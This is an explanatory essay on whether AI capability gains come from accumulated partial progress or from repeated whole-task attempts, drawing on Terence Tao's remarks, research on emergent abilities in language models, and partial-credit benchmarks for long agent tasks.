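# Whether AI capability gains come from cumulative partial progress or from trial and error on whole tasks

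## The two accounts and the terms needed to compare them

Artificial intelligence systems have become much better in recent years at long and difficult tasks, such as writing software and proving theorems, but researchers disagree about how this improvement happens. On one account, capability accumulates as a system masters parts of a task, keeps what it has mastered, and builds on it to achieve larger successes. On the other, the system tries the whole task each time, usually fails, and succeeds because it makes many attempts and can easily discard the failures.

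The disagreement matters for forecasting. If capability accumulates, partial progress on a task today is evidence about later success. If success comes from trial and error on whole tasks, it may follow a long run of failures with almost no warning.

In March 2026, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a 2006 Fields Medalist, proposed a version of the trial-and-error account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He was talking about mathematics, mostly open problems, so applying his claim to programming or to AI progress in general requires further argument.

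### Models, training and verifiers

Large language models, called models here, are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks, and the training procedure adjusts its numbers to make what it did in rewarded attempts more likely. An attempt is one complete try at a task from a fresh start. As a guest on the Limitless Podcast, Patel described the two stages in lay terms as training on trillions of fragments of human text, followed by puzzles in mathematics and coding that are meant to give the models an ability to reason.

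Reward can come from a verifier, which is anything that can tell a correct result from an incorrect one. For software, the verifier is often a test suite, a set of small programs that run the new code and compare its output with the right answer. For mathematics, it can be a proof checker such as Lean, in which mathematicians write a proof as computer code and the computer checks every step. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* shows how strict this checking is. When Tao translated a short proof of his own into Lean in 2023, he could not simply assert that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3. He had to find a proof of that fact in Lean's shared library, and translating the ten-page paper took him nearly a month.

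Developers can give outcome reward, which depends only on the final result of an attempt, or step reward, which goes to intermediate steps or stages. A verifier that accepts or rejects finished work is enough for outcome reward, but step reward requires judging incomplete work, which is often much harder.

An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal (a window for typed commands) or a web browser. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it, so anything the agent finds out during a task is stored in the text of that session or in files it saves.

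### Tao's claim and Patel's reply

A public website collects more than a thousand problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed. By March 2026, AI tools had helped solve about fifty that were still open, but AI had stopped producing new solutions on its own. In *Terence Tao*, Patel asked whether the easy problems had run out. Tao thought so and explained why with an analogy.

Tao said of AI tools in mathematics, "These tools either succeed or they fail." He added that they had been very poor at making partial progress or at identifying intermediate stages to aim for first. He compared mathematical problems to walls in a dark mountain range, some three, six or fifteen feet high and others a mile high, where nobody knows which are which. Human mathematicians light candles, draw maps and look for a partial track that a climber could reach first. The AI tools are like machines that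 can jump two metres, higher than any human. They jump around, sometimes in the wrong direction and sometimes crashing, and occasionally land on top of a low wall that nobody had managed to climb.

Later in the conversation, Tao was more specific about what models lack. When two mathematicians work on a problem that neither can solve, one of them has a promising idea. They test it, it fails, they change it, and they gradually learn what works and what doesn't. Tao said models can imitate this a little, but they can't jump part of the way up, hold on there, pull others up and jump again from the new height. Patel asked whether a model that has worked on a problem understands mathematics any better afterwards. Tao said it doesn't, because a new session retains nothing from the last one and the model is no better at related problems. Perhaps the work becomes a thousandth of a percent of the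 next generation's training data, and those models learn something from it.

The same month, however, Tao told a conference in Los Angeles that current models were "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics, according to Nicholson's *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (2026), published on a forum that OpenAI runs. His complaint is about how the models succeed, and he had already proposed the name "artificial general cleverness" for it. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label*, he meant an ability to solve complex problems by partly improvised means, including chance and raw computing power, which works best when strict tests filter out the wrong answers.

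Patel didn't dispute the picture of the jumping machines, but he pointed out that it has a hopeful reading as well as a gloomy one. The gloomy reading is that the machines only get up walls of a certain height, lower than the ones human experts reach. The hopeful reading is that developers can copy a model. If a model had Tao's ability, somebody could make a million copies, give each a million dollars' worth of computing and set them to a century of research on a million different problems, which nobody can do with Tao himself. Patel called this a waterline, meaning that once the systems reach a given level, they can solve every problem available at that level. The effect wouldn't have to wait for superhuman machines, since a million copies of a middling model can do the same for middling problems.

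Tao agreed. He said AI excels at breadth while human experts excel at depth, and that mathematicians have organised their field around depth because people are bad at breadth. He would like mathematicians to draw up very broad classes of problems, let moderately competent machines make all the easy observations, and leave the remaining hard problems to experts.

So Tao and Patel disagree less than their metaphors suggest. Patel's argument concerns the value of a jump that a million copies can make, and it seems right as far as it goes. But it depends on checking the results. Tao had said earlier in the interview that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless and moved the bottleneck to sorting good ideas from bad ones. A large number of candidate solutions therefore fills in a level only where some verifier can keep up with them. Patel's argument also doesn't explain how the next jump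 gets higher. A million machines that can each jump exactly two metres will never clear a fifteen-foot wall. If the height varies between tries, one machine may eventually get over after a great many tries, but Patel had a different use of copies in mind.

AI models can now solve much harder problems than they could in March. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, according to *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026). Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself, which accepts that models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. OpenAI's announcement doesn't by itself refute Tao's March claim, because he had said then that an AI might get lucky with a prestigious problem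 and find an indirect route to a solution. The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) reported that thousands of OpenAI's agents worked together on Navier–Stokes for four days. That description is equally consistent with thousands of separate attempts at the whole problem and with one long effort in which the agents built on each other's partial progress.

### Three questions inside one claim

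Tao's remarks combine three matters that are worth separating: how people score success, how models learn, and how work on a single problem proceeds.

Whole-task success is a score of one if a result meets every requirement of the task and zero otherwise. Partial credit is a score that rises with the share of requirements or stages completed. Mathematicians can sometimes measure partial progress, although Tao told Patel that they have no way of evaluating it that compares with the plain yes or no of a solved problem. *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a talk Tao gave at Stanford that circulates in an anonymous transcript, includes an example from the history of gaps between prime numbers. The mathematician Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. An open online collaboration then reduced that figure to 246 in about a year, and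 each reduction counted as a result. Whole-task scoring on the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs lie just 2 apart, would give all of this work a zero because none of it proved the conjecture.

The choice of score also matters for forecasts, because some of the most familiar measures of AI progress count completed tasks. A model's time horizon, for instance, is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If a model gets much closer to finishing longer tasks but still doesn't finish them, its time horizon doesn't change.

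Tao's remark about forgetting describes a model in use. During training, the model's weights do change, and the question is whether training builds complex skills out of simpler ones. Reinforcement learning with outcome reward looks like trial and error, because the model makes an attempt, a verifier passes or fails it, and the training procedure adjusts the weights. But a successful attempt consists of many steps, and similar steps occur in other tasks. A model rewarded for a finished proof might get better at the algebra it used and be able to use that algebra in the next proof. It might also learn a trick that helps with only one kind of problem. Only experiments can show which happens, and how often.

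The ledge in Tao's picture belongs to the work on one problem. The usual way to make ledges is decomposition, which means splitting a task into smaller parts that people or machines can do and check separately. Hartnett describes a project of this kind that Tao ran. In November 2023, Tao and three colleagues finished a proof of a conjecture about sums of numbers, and he then invited volunteers to translate it into Lean. One volunteer, a doctoral student, drew up a plan in 13 sections. Tao split the argument into lemmas, the small results that lead up to a theorem, and made them about five lines long, where a normal paper might have twenty. He posted lists of unfinished lemmas, and people claimed them one at a time. Once Lean had accepted a lemma, everyone could use it, and Tao did not have to check it himself.

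An agent can also build on partial progress. If it saves a checked lemma to a file, the next session can start from that lemma, even though the model has learned nothing in between. Tao's point about forgetting is sound for a model that starts a new session without saved work, but it need not hold when the same model can read its earlier results.

The answers to these questions can differ for the same system. Suppose an agent needs twenty lemmas for a theorem and has proved nineteen. Its work has accumulated, but its score for whole-task success is zero. Now suppose a test gives partial credit, and a model completes half the stages on every attempt but always starts again at stage one. No attempt builds on earlier ones, though the model's score of 50% could be mistaken for accumulated progress.

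A model can learn in one way and solve problems in another. It may have acquired its skills gradually, arithmetic before algebra and algebra before calculus, and still try to solve an open problem by blind repetition. Conversely, training on outcome reward alone could conceivably produce a model that splits every problem into lemmas and checks them as it goes, because such attempts succeeded more often. Evidence that models learn gradually therefore doesn't show that they work cumulatively, and a score of zero on a benchmark is weak evidence about how a model learns or how it works.

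### The arithmetic of steps and attempts

Two short formulas come up throughout the debate. Both rest on an assumption of independence.

The chained-steps rule concerns a task that needs n steps, all of which must succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, meaning that the chance of success at one step is the same whatever happened at the others, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. For twenty steps at 90% each, this is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Mathematical proof is an extreme case because, as Tao reminded his Stanford audience, one bad step can invalidate the entire argument if nobody catches it.

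The same worker, who completes the whole task only 12% of the time, scores higher under partial credit. If an examiner marks all twenty steps separately, the average mark is 90%. If the task ends at the first error and the examiner counts the steps completed before it, the average is about 8 out of 20, or 40%. Under the rule, small gains per step also raise whole-task success sharply. If the success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, the worker completes the twenty-step task 36% of the time, and at 99% the figure is 82%. Real steps are seldom independent, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it and a careful agent can notice a mistake and go back. The rule is therefore a baseline, and actual systems may do better or worse.

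The other formula concerns repeated attempts at one task. Researchers write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Say a single attempt succeeds with probability p, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. In every other case at least one has succeeded, which gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Attempts are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the next one's chance of success. If independent attempts each have a 1% chance, ten of them give a little under a 10% chance of at least one success. That chance reaches about 50% after 69 attempts, 90% after 230, and 99% after 459. This calculation doesn't apply to a 1% success rate averaged over many different problems, because some of those problems may have no chance of being solved on any attempt.

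Pass@k also counts successes that nobody has identified. If 230 attempts yield 230 different proofs and two are correct, the user still needs a verifier to find those two. An announced success is also hard to interpret without k. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, lists the number of attempts among the facts that reports of AI results in mathematics often omit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also complains that outsiders can't calculate a success rate from announced solutions because they don't know how many problems the systems tried.

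Together, the formulas show roughly how much a ledge helps. Consider a harder task with twenty steps that each succeed only half the time. By the chained-steps rule, a whole attempt succeeds slightly less than once in a million. If the only check comes at the end and every attempt starts afresh, Patel's million copies, all working on this one task, have about a 61% chance that at least one succeeds. If a verifier can check each step separately and somebody keeps the steps that pass, each step takes two tries on average, and the whole task takes about forty.

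The gap between a million whole attempts and forty tries at single steps somewhat overstates the advantage of accumulation, because it assumes that someone already knows which twenty steps lead to the goal and can check each one separately. On an open problem, finding those steps may be most of the work, and Tao said the tools were poor at it.

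## Whether skills appear gradually or suddenly as models are scaled up

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed dozens of tasks at which small language models failed completely and large ones did not. It defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. If this is right, successively larger models can fail at a task without any sign that success is near, like Tao's jumping machines, which bounce off a wall until one of them lands on top.

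Researchers measure a model's scale by its number of weights, also called parameters, or by the amount of computing used to train it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computing, until scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

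One of the examples shows how a model's failure can mislead researchers about its cause. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was to blame, and they suggested a different design. Google then trained PaLM with the same general design, and it beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

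Wei and colleagues thought these thresholds could change. For example, they expected better training data to lower them. They also saw that scoring might partly explain the jumps, because a test that accepts only an exactly correct answer can hide small improvements until they add up. When they measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer on six of the emergent tasks, they found improvement even among small models that scored near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because some of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, where a model only has to pick an option and doesn't have to get every digit of a long answer right.

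### How exact scoring can turn a slope into a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned the scoring explanation into a formula and tested it. The formula concerns tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces one at a time. In an arithmetic answer, a token might be a single digit.

For each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Its loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one, so a loss of zero means complete confidence in the right answer. Many experiments have found that average loss falls smoothly as models grow, approximately as a power law. If N is the number of parameters, and c and a are positive constants, then

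loss = (c/N)ᵃ

The probability of getting one token right is e raised to the power of minus the loss. This probability therefore also changes smoothly, and it approaches 1 as N grows. Now suppose the examiner gives a point only if all m tokens of the answer are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chained-steps rule gives

accuracy ≈ exp(−m(c/N)ᵃ)

Suppose four models of increasing size get each digit of a five-digit sum right 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. The average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 3.5 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The share of completely correct answers rises from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. The smallest model would most likely score zero on a hundred-problem test, and a reader who saw only the scores would think it couldn't add at all.

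Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors on different tokens aren't independent, so they checked whether the formula described actual models. They had GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The familiar jump appeared when they counted only exact answers, but the same outputs showed steady improvement when they counted how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each answer. With many more test problems, they found that even the smallest models gave exact answers more often than chance. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

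For models they couldn't query, they used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that many research groups wrote together. In a hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, jumps appeared under only 4 of the collection's 39 preferred scores. Two of these, exact string match and multiple choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Exact string match requires the whole answer to be right, and multiple choice grade gives a point if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option.

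The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two scores. If nearly all of them did, nearly all jumps would appear under those scores, whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answered this worry by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and that the other scores showed no jumps. They also noted that with over 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and some ten model families, anybody who searches all the combinations will probably find a few jumps by luck.

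In a last test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced apparent emergence in small image networks, where nobody had reported sudden abilities. These networks get gradually better at reconstructing pictures as they grow, but they seemed to acquire the ability all at once when the researchers counted a picture as reconstructed only if its error fell below a suitably chosen cut-off.

This explains the arithmetic results well but is less convincing for multiple choice. A single question flips from wrong to right when the model rates the correct option as more probable than the others, but a benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands of questions. If they flipped at different model sizes, the average would rise gradually. The average jumps only if many questions flip at about the same size, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim that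 language models can't have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones were products of the analysis.

### Counting successes that are one in a hundred thousand

A gentler score has a drawback, because users usually care about exact answers. Even a few wrong characters can stop a program from running. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) kept the strict score and measured it much more finely.

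The PassUntil method has a model attempt a problem repeatedly until it succeeds once or twice, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If r successes take K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. PassUntil can distinguish a success rate of one in 50,000 from one in 5,000, while an ordinary test with one attempt per problem would usually record a zero for both. Estimates for single problems are rough. A problem with a true rate of one in 10,000 has nearly a 10% chance of yielding a success in the first thousand attempts, which would make it look at least ten times easier than it is. Averaging over problems reduces this error.

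Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They found that small models that seemed to fail completely on ordinary tests did occasionally succeed, and that their success rates rose steadily with size. The formula for exact-match accuracy predicts that log(−log accuracy) should fall along a straight line as log N increases. Hu and colleagues found nearly straight lines on a programming test, a test of reasoning about dates and a test that asks for the name of a film from a few emojis. The film test had been a standard example of emergence.

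They then used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how the largest one would perform. For the programming test, they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. This was their best result and the one they advertised. With the second series of models, the same method had a relative error of about 3% on programming and about 19% on the film test. Even so, a forecaster would have done far better with these curves than with scores that were all zero.

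But the straight line did not fit another group of tasks, which ask a model to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. On five of the eight tasks, success rates improved faster and faster compared with the formula. Hu and colleagues called this accelerated emergence. They fitted curves to it afterward and did not claim to predict it. The other three tasks were so hard for the smallest models that some data points were missing.

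They also asked what could cause the acceleration. They proved that, contrary to a common guess, requiring many steps to all succeed slows growth relative to the straight line when each step follows the formula at its own speed. The quickly improving steps soon stop being a problem, and the slowest step then limits performance on the whole task. Acceleration appears if a model has two different ways of solving the task and the one that improves faster with size overtakes the other. A curve based on this idea fitted their data better, although they called their own check of it superficial.

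A smooth performance curve from small models reflects the method those models use. If larger models learn a better method, forecasts based on the curve can be accurate for a while and then become far too low.

### Thresholds in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, challenged the scoring explanation more strongly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by pre-training loss, the average error in predicting the training text. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly can reach the same loss, so neither parameter count nor training compute alone measures how much a model has learned.

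Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The largest had 32 billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. They saved copies of the models during training, tested them on twelve benchmarks and plotted each copy's scores against its loss. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a model's loss predicted its score regardless of its size.

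On eight benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and reading comprehension, scores rose from the beginning as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar exam in Chinese), and two sets of school mathematics problems, one in English and one in Chinese.

Du and colleagues then repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with continuous scores. The threshold remained when they used the simplest one, the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, did improve before the threshold. Lower Brier scores are better, and giving each of four options 25% results in a score of 0.75. The scores before the threshold were no better than that. A model can thus improve its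 Brier score just by becoming less confident in random answers. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to remove the jumps from LaMDA's multiple-choice results, and some of that smooth improvement may have had the same cause.

So the scoring rule can't account for everything. But Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually past the threshold rather than leaping to a high level. For the mathematics problems, they reported only the share of exact final answers, so the threshold there could still come from the need to chain steps together. The value of 2.2 also depends on their training text and how they divided it into tokens, so it can't be applied directly to another developer's models.

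### Identical models with different luck

Experiments on scaling usually train only one model at each size because training is expensive, which makes the role of chance easy to miss. A random number generator sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training examples, and the number that starts the generator is called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seeds.

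Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with the digits of the answer in reverse order, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, most models either had clearly learned a method that works on longer numbers or had clearly not, with few in between. As size increased, the most common result jumped suddenly at a certain point, although the share of successful models had been growing gradually.

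A researcher who trains one model per size sees only one of the outcomes that different random seeds could produce at that size. If the model at one size fails and the model at the next size succeeds, the curve shows a jump, although the probability of success may have changed only a little. With other seeds, the same experiment gives an almost straight line.

These experiments also showed a real threshold. No model with fewer than three layers succeeded. When Zhao and colleagues varied width instead, no model succeeded with fewer than two attention heads (components that select which earlier tokens to use) per layer. But models had to be well above this threshold before most of them succeeded. The two groups also remained under continuous scores, so strict marking alone doesn't explain the split.

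A further experiment used Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, to come closer to ordinary language models. Repeating the pre-training many times would have cost too much, so the experiment reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random numbers and retrained the models 80 times for each mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU questions, most copies of the 500-million-parameter model scored near zero. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored around the level of guessing or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed much less MMLU material to recover.

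Much of the difference between the two groups was due to whether a model had learned to answer with one of the four letters. A model that hasn't learned this scores zero, whatever it knows about history or law. The experiment therefore reveals less about how a model acquires knowledge than the name MMLU suggests, but it clearly shows that lacking one small skill can prevent a test from measuring all the others.

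### Why combined skills can appear suddenly

Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed a general theory along these lines in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). It assumes that a network's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. The network learns the most frequently useful quanta first. The theory also assumes that frequency of use follows a power law, with a few quanta used constantly and a very long list used rarely.

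Many skills that are each learned suddenly can together produce a smooth loss curve. Suppose the kth most common skill, or quantum, matters for a share of predictions proportional to 1/k², and each missing quantum adds the same loss whenever it matters. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an avoidable loss proportional to the sum of 1/k² for all k above n, which is about 1/n. Learning twice as many quanta therefore roughly halves the avoidable loss. If larger networks learn proportionally more quanta, their average loss falls as a smooth power law.

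Suppose a task requires the 10th, the 200th and the 5,000th quantum. Whole-task success stays at zero until the network learns the last of them, then appears suddenly, even though the network had learned the other two long before. This is partial progress in Tao's sense, since the network keeps what it has learned and uses it later, but a forecaster who looks only at the task score would miss it.

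Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy data. In language models, they used gradients (the small corrections that training would make to the parameters after each prediction) to group predictions that seemed to draw on the same skill. The frequencies of these groups roughly followed the expected power law, a finding they called tentative. Later work supports parts of the theory and disputes others. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory with a model in which networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, rather than one at a time.

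Combined skills can appear quickly even if each part improves slowly. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) describes experiments in which diffusion models, which generate images, learned separate concepts and then had to combine them in ways not found in the training images. The success rates for the separate concepts multiplied, as they do for steps under the chained-steps rule, so gradual gains on each concept produced a sudden gain on the combination. The experiments used a small synthetic world, and it is a hypothesis that the same multiplication explains jumps in large models.

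### Progress that the error rate doesn't show

Both explanations break a hard skill into parts that someone could in principle test separately. Some tasks have no such parts, and a network's error rate on them can stay flat for most of training. Parity is the standard example. The network receives a row of inputs, each +1 or −1, and has to output the product of a few of them without being told which. Identifying one of them doesn't help, because the product is equally likely to be +1 or −1 as long as any factor is unknown.

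*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether networks learn parity by searching blindly until they find the right inputs. A variety of networks learned parities, and their training curves showed a long flat stretch followed by a sudden drop in error. But mathematical analysis showed that blind search doesn't explain these curves. The ordinary training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the error on a random sample of examples. On average, these adjustments were slightly larger for the inputs that mattered than for the rest. The difference built up throughout the flat stretch, but it didn't affect the loss or error noticeably until it was large enough to change the output.

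The parity result is the best evidence in the dispute that a sudden success need not come from luck. A network learning parity fails for a long time and then succeeds, which looks just like trial and error on whole tasks, but it accumulates progress internally the entire time. However, this result concerns training, and it gives no reason to think that a finished model, whose parameters no longer change, accumulates progress between failed attempts at a theorem.

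Hidden progress on parity is slow, and a small change to the task makes it much faster. Suppose there are d inputs, and the network has to learn one of two functions:

A: x₁x₂x₃

B: x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Function B is far easier to learn than A, even though it contains A and two additional terms. In A, knowing any one or two inputs doesn't help predict the answer, which is still +1 half the time. In B, the answer averages +1 when x₁ is +1 and −1 when x₁ is −1, so the network can immediately distinguish x₁ from the irrelevant inputs. It can detect x₂ only after it takes x₁ into account. Among the examples with x₁ = +1, the answer averages 2 if x₂ is +1 and 0 if x₂ is −1. Finding x₁ and x₂ then lets the network find x₃, because when the first two are both +1, the answer is 3 if x₃ is +1 and 1 if x₃ is −1.

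The same thing can be read off from the nudges. A simple network contains units that compute σ(w·x), where w·x is a weighted sum of the inputs and σ is a fixed curve. Early in training, the network's output is close to zero, and the nudge to weight wⱼ is proportional to the average of

f(x) · σ′(w·x) · xⱼ

where f is the function to be learned and σ′ is the slope of the curve. For function B and the first weight, f(x)·x₁ contains x₁·x₁, which always equals 1. The nudge therefore has a definite size, however many irrelevant inputs there are. As w₁ grows, the slope σ′ starts to depend on x₁. The average for the second weight then contains x₁x₂·x₁·x₂, which again equals 1, and w₂ begins to grow. After that the slope depends on x₁x₂ as well, and w₃ follows in the same way.

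With function A, the first weight is nudged only to the extent that the slope varies with the product x₂x₃. If the starting weights are random and about 1/√d in size, that effect is proportional to w₂w₃, or about 1/d. With a hundred inputs (d = 100), it is about 1% of the nudge in function B. An average over n random examples has an error of about 1/√n, so it takes roughly 10,000 examples to distinguish a 1% nudge from noise.

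Finding inputs one at a time saves work much as checking steps separately does. A hundred inputs contain 161,700 possible groups of three, but finding the right three would take at most 297 tests if each could be found separately.

Functions such as B are called staircases. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) gives a condition that determines, almost exactly, which functions of this kind a two-layer network can learn when the amount of training grows only in proportion to d. The condition is that the function's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. B meets this condition, but A does not, because its only term adds three new inputs at once.

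The mathematics covers only tiny networks and artificial functions, but it suggests that the same training method might accumulate skill on some tasks and make little progress on others, depending on whether the training data contains the lower steps. Ordinary text is full of easy sums, short arguments and simple programs alongside hard ones, and these may serve as the terms x₁ and x₁x₂ did. An unsolved problem whose partial results nobody has written down might give a network no lower steps to learn from. This is a conjecture based on the toy case.

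### From toy networks to language models

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find such events inside real language models. It examined Pythia, a public family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The study used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each.

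In one task, a model reads the numbers from 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned it, at different and apparently random points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, usually a thousand training steps later. That is abrupt in a training run of 143,000 steps. Strict right-or-wrong scoring can't have produced the jump, because it appeared in the probability itself.

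Baherwani and colleagues then compared the attention heads just before and after the change. Two heads had gone from spreading their attention almost evenly to a clear pattern. One attended to the previous token, and the other copied the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The model needed both. The researchers then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later version of the model and imposed them on the earlier version, changing nothing else. The earlier version recovered most of the improvement. So it already had most of what the skill required, and had been missing the attention patterns that pick out the relevant tokens.

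In a companion experiment on an artificial task, the slow part was again finding the relevant pieces. A one-layer network had to compute 16 outputs, each the parity of three inputs. Its loss fell in separate drops, one each time the network learned which inputs determined an output. When Baherwani and colleagues pushed its attention towards the right inputs from the start, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately.

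They interpret these results as abrupt learning. Barak's parities are a reason for some caution, because a probability near zero is the kind of measurement that missed the gradual progress in that case. The attention patterns looked nearly uniform shortly before the change, but a slight bias could have been growing in them for some time. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports sudden changes in small models, using continuous measurements of their internal state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

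The table shows how large the models behind each result were.

| Result | Source | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Scores jump at a certain size | Wei and colleagues | 540 billion parameters |
| Jumps in arithmetic vanish under a different score | Schaeffer and colleagues | 175 billion |
| Scores leave chance at a certain training loss | Du and colleagues | 32 billion |
| Very rare successes grow predictably, with exceptions | Hu and colleagues | 2.4 billion |
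| Different seeds give two separate groups of results | Zhao and colleagues | 1.5 billion, partly retrained |
| Skills arrive abruptly with attention patterns | Baherwani and colleagues | 410 million |
| Hidden progress and staircases | Barak and colleagues; *The merged-staircase property* | Small networks on artificial tasks |

The two results on the largest models come from testing them after training was finished. Experiments that track skills during training, or repeat training with different seeds, use much smaller models, mainly because of the cost. These experiments have not shown that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters acquires its hardest skills in the same way.

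In the experiments of both Zhao and Baherwani, luck mattered most for models that were barely large enough for a skill, and larger models acquired the same skill more reliably. This pattern probably does carry over to frontier models. If so, chance should have little effect on whether a new model can do long addition, and a much larger effect on whether it can do something no earlier model could. A developer who trains only one such model may not be able to tell whether a missing skill is out of reach or would have appeared with another random seed.

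## What partial credit shows about agents on long tasks

The scaling experiments mostly used questions with short answers, such as a sum or a choice between four letters. Whole-task scoring hides far more partial progress on tasks that take a skilled person an hour or more, because an agent can do most of the work correctly and still score zero for one wrong figure. Several benchmarks from 2026 therefore record how far an agent got as well as whether it finished. These partial scores allow a fairly direct test of Tao's remark that AI tools either succeed or fail. If the remark is true of agents, most failed attempts should earn almost no partial credit.

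### How benchmarks split and score a long task

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) wrote 396 tasks for *Beyond pass@1* and divided each into three to six subtasks, with weights that add up to 1. In one task, an agent must repair a program that sends a database many more queries than it needs. The agent earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a repair that reduces the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the program's tests. An agent that speeds up the program but damages the data and fails the tests scores 0.60, though a user might well prefer the slow program. With equal weights, the agent would score 0.50.

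In general, if subtask k has weight wₖ and the agent's result on it is rₖ, a number between 0 and 1, the score for the whole task is

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) applies this formula to 46 tasks that agents carry out through a terminal, such as repairing a climate analysis or reproducing a published experiment. Some subtasks are pass or fail, such as whether all the tests run without error, while others have a sliding score. A reproduced measurement gets full marks if it is close enough to the reference value and loses marks as the error grows. In a game, the score may be the share of levels won. The grader inspects only the final files and outputs, and most of the weight is on hidden cases that are harder than the examples the agent can see, so an agent that memorises those examples gets little credit.

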